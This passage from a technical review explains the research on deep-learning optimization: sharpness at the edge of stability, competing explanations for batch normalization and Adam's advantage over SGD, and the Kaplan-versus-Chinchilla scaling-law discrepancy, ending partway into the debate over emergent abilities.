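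They found the same behavior in fully connected and convolutional networks, and in a small transformer. With ordinary SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved for a simple function why training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. Theorists are still working on a more general account, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

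If the learning rate sets the sharpness, two networks trained at the same learning rate will differ little in sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained ReLU networks with and without batch normalization on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both, the sharpness and the smoothness measure used by Santurkar and colleagues ended up near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They noticed the same thing in the original VGG results, where the learning rate was 0.1 and the smoothness measure was around 2/0.1 = 20 for both networks, although it fluctuated less in the normalized one.

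The original linear networks showed a large difference in smoothness, but Santurkar and colleagues measured it over distances up to 30 times the length of a training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement at the actual step length, the difference disappeared. The original result was therefore an estimator artifact when used as evidence about the path that training followed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still help explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps.

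The VGG experiments on all of CIFAR-10 are also hard for the smoothness account to explain. At a learning rate of 0.16, the normalized network needed 329 steps to fit the training data and the unnormalized one needed 1,782. The limit on sharpness was 2/0.16 = 12.5 for both, so lower sharpness is unlikely to explain the difference. A higher learning rate cannot explain it either, although 0.16 may have suited one network better than the other. At initialization, the normalized network was about ten times as sharp as the unnormalized one (6.4 against 0.64), so normalization does not always flatten the loss at that point.

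The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that internal covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation, but it gives the smoother landscape as the intuition for why batch normalization works. The smoother landscape explanation has thus entered teaching in much the same way as internal covariate shift did.

### Larger learning rates

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. Their 110-layer ResNet trained well on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 with batch normalization. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001, its test accuracy was no better than the unnormalized network's.

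"Understanding Batch Normalization" (Bjorck et al., 2018) attributes the limit on the learning rate to activations that grow with depth. In an unnormalized network, a single large update could make the activations in late layers orders of magnitude larger than those in early layers, and the loss then diverged. Normalizing only the output of the last residual block allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from full batch normalization. This result also counts against the theory that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, because the inputs to all the earlier layers remained unnormalized.

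Giving both networks the same learning rate is a better test than only adding normalization, but the same rate can have different effects in the two networks. In a normalized layer, the relative step size depends on the length of the weight vector. Scaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to them. Without weight decay, each step therefore makes the weights longer and later steps relatively smaller, which in effect lowers the learning rate. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) proved that for such weights, gradient descent with a fixed rate such as 0.3 approaches a point of zero gradient about as fast as the best guarantee for a well-tuned rate. Normalization may therefore help by making the choice of learning rate less critical, as well as by raising its upper limit.

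### Small residual branches

In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) found that larger learning rates helped only when the batch was also large. With small batches, the best learning rate was similar with and without normalization, and well below the highest stable rate, but the normalized networks still performed better.

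Their own explanation applies to residual networks, where a skip connection carries each block's input forward and the block adds the output of a *branch* of layers to it. At initialization, the output of an unnormalized branch has about the same variance as its input, so the variance about doubles with every block. The output of a normalized branch has a variance of about 1 at any depth, so the total grows by only about 1 per block. The 100th branch then contributes about 1% of the variance of its block's output. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start out passing their input along almost unchanged, which keeps signals and gradients stable.

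To test this, De and Smith removed normalization and multiplied each branch by a learned number, a method they call SkipInit. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several starting values for this number and tuned the learning rate separately for each. In the table, d is the number of blocks.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
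| No normalization, multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No normalization, multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalization, multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalization, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

The last row is a control in which dividing by √2 keeps the variance from exploding but leaves the branch as strong as the skip connection. The deepest network still did not train, so preventing explosion was not enough. De and Smith also tested networks that kept batch normalization but placed it where it did not shrink the branches relative to the skip connections, and these failed at large depths. Across these experiments, very deep networks trained only when the branches were small relative to the skip connections, with or without batch normalization.

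This does not directly contradict Bjorck and colleagues, because the lowest learning rate De and Smith tried was about 0.001, ten times the rate Bjorck and colleagues needed for their unnormalized network. Branches that are too strong may be why such networks require tiny learning rates.

Small branches cannot be the whole explanation, because VGG has no skip connections and still benefits from batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues had left out ResNets because skip connections seemed to provide similar benefits. Even in residual networks, SkipInit reached training losses similar to those of batch normalization but slightly lower test accuracy. This gap may come from the regularizing noise of the batch statistics. Batch normalization most likely has several useful effects, whose relative importance depends on the architecture and the batch size.

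### Transformers that train without normalization

Most transformers use *layer normalization*, which standardizes the activations within each token instead of across a batch, or a variant of it that skips subtracting the mean. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted what these layers do in trained models. About 99% of the values passed through almost linearly, but the layers compressed the extreme ones, and the overall curve looked like tanh. They therefore replaced each normalization layer with *Dynamic Tanh*,

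DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β,

where α, β and γ are learned. The function treats every value separately, without computing a mean or variance.

An image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. In language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, the two methods' final losses differed by at most 0.01. The language models needed an extra learned multiplier after the first layer and different starting values for α, but otherwise used the original recipe.

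So transformers of this size do not need layers that fix the mean and variance of their activations. Dynamic Tanh also puts extreme values on the flat ends of a tanh, and the models still train well. This weakens the argument that normalization helps by keeping units off the flat ends of their activation functions.

Dynamic Tanh only approximates layer normalization. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function that treats outliers more like layer normalization does. But a close match to layer normalization may not be necessary. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched over many functions and chose an S-shaped curve based on the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This curve did better than layer normalization and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. It did not fit the training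 data more closely, so the improvement apparently came from better generalization.

These replacements keep activations from exploding and may also keep the residual branches small, so they do not show which of the remaining explanations is right. Tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the input to each branch is bounded while the signal on the skip path can grow from block to block. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the tanh but scaling every branch up to the strength of its skip connection. If deep transformers then failed to train, as De and Smith's convolutional networks did, bounded activations alone would not be enough.

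## Why Adam beats SGD on language models

Like batch normalization, the optimizer Adam changes several things about training at once, which makes its success hard to explain. Engineers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW because SGD usually ends at a higher loss, often much higher. SGD often does as well as Adam on image classifiers. Researchers have attributed the difference to noisy gradients, rare words and the uneven structure of transformers. Most of their experiments compared the two optimizers at a single batch size, and the result depends heavily on that batch size.

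### The update rules

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients g and moves each weight w against it:

m ← βm + g, w ← w − ηm.

Here η is the learning rate, and the momentum β sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the gradient g stays the same, m builds up to g/(1 − β), which is 10g for β = 0.9 and 50g for β = 0.98.

*Sign descent* ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount:

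w ← w − η sign(g).

*Adam* keeps one running average of the gradient and another of its square, separately for every weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

At step t, Adam computes m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) to correct for the averages m and v starting at zero. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, Adam's step is ηg/√(g²), which is sign descent.

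Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second, while sign descent and Adam move both by about η. Now suppose a weight's gradient flips between 1 and −1 at every step. Sign descent still takes full steps back and forth, but Adam with β₁ = 0.9 settles into steps of about 0.05η, because its running average of the gradient is close to zero. Adam therefore acts like sign descent when gradients are consistent and takes smaller steps when they are not.

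### Heavy-tailed noise and full-batch training

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* that SGD does badly on language partly because the gradient noise is heavy-tailed. They held the weights at their initial values and measured the length of the noise vector for many batches. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the lengths clustered tightly. For the language model BERT, some batches were far noisier than average, and the estimated variance had not settled even with almost ten million samples. Pooling different parameters explained the heavy tail in the work of Şimşekli and colleagues, but it cannot explain this one, because Zhang and colleagues took one length per batch at fixed weights.

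The proposed mechanism is that SGD's step is proportional to the gradient, so a single huge, misleading gradient can move the weights far in the wrong direction. *Clipping* prevents this by capping the gradient's length, and Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that clipped SGD converges as fast as any method can in the worst case under such noise.

In BERT pretraining, clipping sped up SGD but left it far behind Adam. Clipping each weight's entry separately, with a cap that adapted during training, did better than Adam. In a 12-layer BERT, it reached a validation loss of 1.615, compared with Adam's 1.718. But this is a confounded test of the noise explanation, because clipping entries separately also changes the direction of the step. If every entry exceeds a common cap in magnitude, the result is sign descent.

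In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether Adam's advantage comes from coping with noise in the gradients. They removed the noise by computing every gradient on the full training set, and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and batch size. If the explanation were right, Adam's advantage should have disappeared. On three language tasks with transformers, it stayed about the same or grew. They also compared several batch sizes after similar numbers of steps, since full-batch runs take far fewer, and the gap between Adam and SGD again widened as the batches grew.

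That result overturned the view that heavy-tailed noise is the main explanation, though the noise may still matter at small batch sizes. The full-batch runs were short, so they may reflect only the beginning of training. They also used a constant learning rate and only two momentum values, 0 and 0.9.

In the same experiments, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD with small batches but closed most of the gap to Adam with the full dataset. Scaling every gradient to the same length, which doesn't change its direction, helped less. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found more evidence that direction matters. They trained a language model with large batches, taking the direction of each step from one optimizer and its length from the other. Adam's direction with SGD's step length worked about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination did about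 as badly as SGD. These results help explain how Adam gets its advantage, but they don't show which property of language models makes its directions better.

### Rare words

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that Adam's advantage comes from the distribution of word frequencies. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large share. They trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss in every group, but SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens.

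A simplified loss shows why. Each word k has its own weight w_k and frequency π_k, and the loss is the sum of ½π_k w_k². Each step of gradient descent then multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k, where η is the learning rate. If the most common word has a frequency of 0.1, a learning rate of 10 brings its weight to zero in one step, and a rate above 20 would make it diverge. But at a rate of 10, the weight for a word with frequency 0.0001 shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount per step, regardless of frequency.

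Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues mainly tested the proposed cause by adding it to tasks that normally lack it. On ordinary MNIST digits, gradient descent and Adam both reached a loss near zero. The researchers then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. These rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. The researchers saw a similar contrast on ImageNet after removing images so that class sizes followed the 1/k rule, and in a linear model with random inputs. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

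This is good evidence that rare classes can cause a gap between Adam and SGD, but it does not show that they are necessary for one. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues did not claim that rare classes were the only cause.

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested whether Adam still beats SGD when no token is especially rare. They trained a small GPT on the human genome with one token per nucleotide. The vocabulary had five tokens, the four nucleotides and a placeholder for unsequenced positions, and the nucleotides were almost equally common. With 256 sequences per batch, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. Adam also beat SGD at predicting a chemical property of molecules, where the output is a number rather than a class.

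So a gap does not require imbalance among the predicted tokens. The data could still be imbalanced at the level of longer patterns, some of which are much more common in DNA than others. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues had suggested something similar for text, where whole sentences and the rules needed to understand a paragraph may also have uneven frequencies. The genome experiment does not test this broader explanation.

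Rare classes are not always enough to give Adam a large advantage either. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues repeated the experiment with imbalanced ImageNet classes on an image transformer and found that Adam's final training loss was 0.183 lower than SGD's. With a more modern transformer and gradient clipping, the difference fell to 0.012, although the classes were just as imbalanced. The newer recipe changed the activation function, the normalization and the way images are fed into the network, among other things, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

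### Uneven curvature across layers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked for the cause in the architecture. A convolutional network mostly repeats one kind of layer, while a transformer combines embeddings, attention and feed-forward layers. Zhang and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss for each block of weights, using the eigenvalues of that block's part of the Hessian. The eigenvalues were similar across blocks in convolutional networks but differed greatly in transformers, so a single learning rate could not suit every block of a transformer.

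Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared Adam with gradient descent on a quadratic loss with nine eigenvalues: 1, 2, 3, 99, 100, 101, 4,998, 4,999 and 5,000. They divided the eigenvalues into three blocks in two ways. Adam was much faster when each block contained eigenvalues of similar size, but the two methods were about equally fast when each block contained a small, a medium and a large eigenvalue. The guaranteed speed of gradient descent depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 5,000 either way. Adam can do better when the eigenvalues in each block are similar because the ratio within each block is then at most 3, and Adam can give each block a suitable step size.

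They used the average difference between blocks as a score, which can be computed before training. The score was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for an image transformer, and SGD fell further behind Adam as it rose. SGD also lagged on MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention that scored 35. They described uneven curvature as one important cause of the gap.

Other experiments narrowed this explanation. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues replaced the attention in a 50-million-parameter GPT with gated convolutions. SGD's final loss was then about 10% higher than Adam's, compared with about 8% in the original model. The gap therefore does not depend on attention, although the convolutional model's blocks may be uneven too.

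The image results are a bigger problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found Adam far ahead on an image transformer trained on ImageNet, whereas Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues found no large gap there unless they made the classes imbalanced. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained an image transformer for one pass over ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 19,000 unevenly distributed classes, and SGD ended with a loss about 12% lower than Adam's. This also counts against rare classes as a sufficient cause. Their transformer was smaller and newer in design than the one that scored 286, so its curvature may have been more even, but a transformer architecture is clearly not enough to make Adam win.

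Training different layers with different optimizers shows where Adam helps most. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained the 50-million-parameter GPT with Adam for the output layer and SGD for everything else, they closed 69% of the gap. Using Adam only for the embedding layer closed 33%, and using it only for the normalization layers closed about a tenth. The output and embedding layers both have separate weights for each token in the vocabulary, so the result fits the rare-word explanation. It also fits the uneven-curvature explanation, because these layers differ from the rest of the network.

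### Batch size and momentum as confounders

Many earlier comparisons tuned the learning rate but not the batch size or momentum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the default momentum of 0.9 for SGD, with batches of 1,024 images, or 245,760 tokens for GPT-2. Batches of this size are common, but they put SGD at a disadvantage.

Srećković and colleagues asked when SGD works on language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens, in sequences of 512, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. The results below are in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

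| Sequences per batch | Approximate steps | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

SGD nearly matched Adam with small batches, but with large ones its perplexity was more than twice Adam's. The data and architecture were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain why the gap depended on batch size. Srećković and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency and found that SGD was particularly bad at rare ones in the large-batch runs, as Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues would predict. SGD did not have this extra problem with rare tokens in the small-batch runs, though token frequencies were just as unequal.

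SGD's best momentum was 0.98 for the two smaller batch sizes, so a study that leaves momentum at 0.9 compares Adam with a weaker version of SGD. Raising the momentum without retuning the learning rate would also be unfair, because going from 0.9 to 0.98 makes the accumulated step about five times as large when gradients are steady.

Larger batches also meant fewer steps, as in the large-batch experiments by Keskar and colleagues. Srećković and colleagues therefore also trained for longer at several batch sizes, and the gap between Adam and SGD shrank as the number of steps grew. SGD still works with large batches, but it gains much less than Adam from each increase in batch size.

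Their explanation for this difference starts from sign descent. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1, and the noise from a single example is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. With one example per batch, the measured gradient has the right sign 54% of the time and the wrong sign 46% of the time, so the weight moves on average at 8% of the speed it would reach if every step had the right sign. With 100 examples it moves at 68% of that speed, and with 10,000 at essentially 100%. SGD's average step is 0.1 times the learning rate at every batch size, because averaging more examples reduces the noise without changing the mean. Raising SGD's learning rate can make up for having fewer steps, but only until the steepest directions become unstable.

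SGD even ended with a lower loss than Adam in two longer small-batch comparisons by Srećković and colleagues. The first trained a 410-million-parameter model with 8 sequences per batch for 500,000 steps, and the second trained a 1-billion-parameter model with 16 sequences per batch for 850,000 steps.

These victories are also confounded, because Adam's β₂ was fixed at 0.95. Its average of squared gradients therefore covered only about the last 20 steps, which makes the estimate noisy when each batch is small. In a 50-million-parameter GPT, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that Adam performed about as well as SGD with 16 sequences per batch once they raised β₂ to 0.999. With one sequence per batch, Adam needed a β₂ of 0.9999. At such values the average changes so slowly that each weight has a nearly constant learning rate, and Adam behaves much more like SGD. SGD is therefore competitive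 at small batch sizes, but its lead over Adam may come from an unsuitable β₂.

### A crossover batch size

In June 2026, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues published the broadest comparison of Adam and SGD so far. They trained a transformer and another kind of network on each of four types of data (text, images, DNA and molecules). For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers together, and they kept the total number of training examples fixed. The 50-million-parameter GPT alone took 200 runs.

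As batches grew, the advantage shifted from SGD toward Adam in every setting. In most settings, SGD had the lower training loss below some *crossover batch size*, and Adam had the lower loss above it. With both architectures, the crossover came at much larger batches for images than for the other data. Adam beat SGD on DNA even with one sequence per batch, while SGD beat Adam with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K even with 65,536 images per batch.

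With 1,024 examples per batch, a GPT on text is above its crossover and a ResNet-50 on images is below its own. Comparing the two only at that batch size could make Adam's advantage look like a fixed property of language or transformers, when part of it depends on the batch size.

The crossover also depends on the architecture. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues gradually modified a ResNet-50 to resemble ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. One change replaced ReLU with *GeLU*, a smooth function with almost the same shape. They trained every version on ImageNet-21K in batches of 1,024 images. A positive difference in the last column means SGD did better.

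| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | +0.797 |
| with GeLU | 5.817 | 5.233 | +0.584 |
| with layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 | +0.563 |
| with layer normalization and GeLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | −0.031 |
| with both and depthwise convolutions | 6.071 | 6.791 | −0.720 |

GeLU alone reduced SGD's lead by about 0.21. In a network that already had layer normalization, it reduced the lead by about 0.59 and put Adam slightly ahead. A study using only one of these networks would have reached a different conclusion about how much the activation function matters.

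Layer normalization made the original network's loss much higher with both optimizers. GeLU then reversed about nine-tenths of that increase for Adam but slightly less than half for SGD. GeLU's larger effect in the network with layer normalization may therefore come from fixing a network that trained badly, rather than from a general tendency to favor Adam. GeLU also lowered SGD's loss both with and without layer normalization, so the advantage moved toward Adam only because Adam's loss fell more.

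### A model of the crossover, and its limits

To explain the crossover, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues compared theoretical bounds on how fast two simpler methods converge. They used SGD with steps scaled to a fixed length in place of clipped SGD, and sign descent with momentum in place of Adam. The curvature of the loss limits how large a step each method can take. For SGD, the limit depends on L₂, the largest curvature in any direction. For sign descent, it depends on L∞. Sign descent moves all the weights at once, so the curvatures can add up, and in a quadratic loss where each weight has its own curvature, L∞ is the sum of all of them.

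The bounds depend on the ratio r = L∞/L₂, which lies between 1 and the number of weights d. If r is below d^(1/3), larger batches shift the advantage toward sign descent, which either overtakes SGD as the batch grows or leads at every batch size. If r is above d^(1/3), SGD wins at every batch size. With 1,000 weights, the threshold is 10. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and the other 999 have a curvature of 0.1, the curvatures sum to about 200 and r is about 200/100 = 2, so sign descent can win. If all 1,000 curvatures are equal, r is 1,000 and SGD wins. This is consistent with the claim by Zhang, Chen and colleagues that uneven curvature favors Adam, but in this model the outcome also depends on noise and batch size.

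The model fits the experiments partly because it allows so many outcomes. It rules out only one pattern, in which Adam leads at small batch sizes and SGD leads at large ones. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also assigned each network to a case after seeing which optimizer won. Measuring r before training and predicting the crossover from it would be a much harder test. The bound for sign descent measures progress by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, while the bound for SGD uses the gradient's Euclidean length. The sum can be up to √d times as large, which biases the comparison against sign descent.

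The experiments also have limits. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues mostly set β₁ and β₂ to the same value to keep the search manageable. This put Adam at a disadvantage with very small batches, so the crossover on text may partly reflect the restriction. The main runs omitted weight decay, which most practical recipes use, but adding it to some text and image runs did not change the overall pattern. Most of the models were small, but a 250-million-parameter GPT and a 128-million-parameter image transformer also showed the shift. Since every run used the same number of examples, larger batches again meant fewer steps. When the image transformer trained for more passes over the data, the gap shrank toward zero regardless of which optimizer had been ahead.

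All three original explanations describe something that can contribute to Adam's advantage in some settings, and their proponents mostly claimed no more than that. No single one explains the gap everywhere it appears. Extreme gradients can hurt unclipped SGD, but they cannot explain a gap that remains without gradient noise. Rare classes and uneven curvature can each slow SGD down, by an amount that depends on the batch size and the rest of the network.

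The practical advice for large training runs hardly changes, because spreading the work over many chips requires large batches, where Adam usually wins on text. On a single chip, SGD is a more serious option than people usually assume. It stores one running value per weight, while Adam stores two, and a chip with little memory can only fit small batches anyway.

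## Which changes with model size are real

Adam's lead over SGD grows with the batch size, and engineers usually train larger models with larger batches. A comparison across model sizes could therefore show Adam pulling ahead even if size itself had no effect. Many claims about regime shifts have a similar problem. Larger models usually get more data and less thorough hyperparameter tuning, and some performance metrics jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly. It is still unclear whether compression in language models depends on size, and whether small and large models use the same mechanism for in-context learning. Researchers have made more progress on four other apparent changes.

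### Two rules for dividing compute

Training a language model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to compute the gradient. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimated that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found exponents of about 0.5 for both, so the same increase in compute should make each grow about 3.2-fold.

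The two rules give very different advice for large budgets. The language model Gopher took about 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. Kaplan and colleagues' formula is

N ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73.

The fraction is about 6,667, and 6,667^0.73 is about 619, so the best model would have about 800 billion parameters. Dividing the budget by six times that parameter count gives about 120 billion tokens. This figure is rough because the formula leaves out some of the compute and the largest model used to derive it had only 1.5 billion parameters.

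| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' rule | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used AdamW, while Gopher used Adam, so the split between parameters and data may not account for the whole improvement.

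Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million. The disagreement could therefore have reflected a real change with model size, with small models gaining more from extra parameters and large ones gaining equally from parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning rate schedule instead. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had hardly decayed by the time a short run ended.

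### What produced the larger exponent

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup, then corrected it step by step. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. The last column is the range of the best ratio across the budgets they tried.

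| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the cost of the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave 0.88, which they had lowered by adjusting for batch size.

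The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute counts, although it accounts for about 10% of the total for the larger models in this range and about 90% for the smallest. *Warmup*, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model they trained. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only 100 million tokens, about 6% of that warmup. To get through the warmup, small models therefore had to train for longer than they should have. The batches were also too large for small models, because at 524,288 tokens per batch, 100 million tokens are enough for only about 190 updates.

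Matching the learning rate decay to each run barely changed the exponent, and the final setup agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues' result while using a constant learning rate. They were therefore wrong to attribute the discrepancy to decay, although decay does lower the loss. Extrapolating from the tuned runs also predicted the best model size at Chinchilla's budget to within 15%, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is hard to reconcile with small models following a different rule.

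In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the discrepancy to the parameter count alone. Their argument starts from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink with more parameters and more data. For a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent is close to 0.5 if α and β are about equal.

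Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. Pearce and Song found that a model with n other parameters has about n + 47,491 × n^(1/3) parameters in total. Embeddings make up over 80% of the total for n = 1 million, but less than 5% for n = 1 billion. In the smallest models the total is nearly proportional to n^(1/3), so the loss term A/N^α shrinks only as 1/n^(α/3). The best n then grows as compute to the power β/(α/3+β). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, leaving embeddings out of the count raises this exponent from 0.51 to 0.76 for the same small models.

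Pearce and Song's simulation over Kaplan and colleagues' range of model sizes gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the fitted constants. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings, so the higher exponent is an estimator artifact in this case. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because doing so gave them a cleaner trend across models of different depths.

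The two explanations of the discrepancy overlap, so the size of each step in Porian and colleagues' table can depend on the order of the corrections. Correcting the warmup first might have made its effect larger or smaller. Both papers still conclude that the apparent change with size came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted and trained small models.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fits

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Two gave 0.50 and 0.49, while the third, which used the loss formula, gave 0.46. A difference of 0.04 matters when extrapolating to large budgets. The third fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, far more than the 20 they used.

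*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure. Refitting the formula to these points gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, and with its settings this made it stop before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

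The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The published paper also introduced an error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term of the loss by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

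The second method trains models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines systematic biases in this procedure, including those from asymmetric loss curves and from testing a range of model sizes that is not centered on the optimum. A parabola is symmetric, but under the loss formula the true curve is symmetric in the logarithm of model size only if α equals β. An error that grows or shrinks with the budget, rather than multiplying every estimate by the same factor, changes the exponent that relates best size to budget and could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

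In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the published parameter counts for all 50 models differed from those given by a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. The main result, a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, held whichever count they used. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but left it roughly constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting up to about 40 million parameters moved α between 0.199 and 0.481. With β at 0.366, the exponent for model size then ranges from 0.65 to 0.43. An additive error distorts the exponent more because it is proportionally large for small models and negligible for large ones, as with the missing embeddings.

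A small regime shift may still exist at the largest compute budgets, where Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow slightly more slowly than a power law predicts. The later experiments were too small to test this.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Scaling laws describe a loss that falls smoothly, but performance on particular tasks often looks much more abrupt. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

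Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. Under *exact match*, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p^10. The expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

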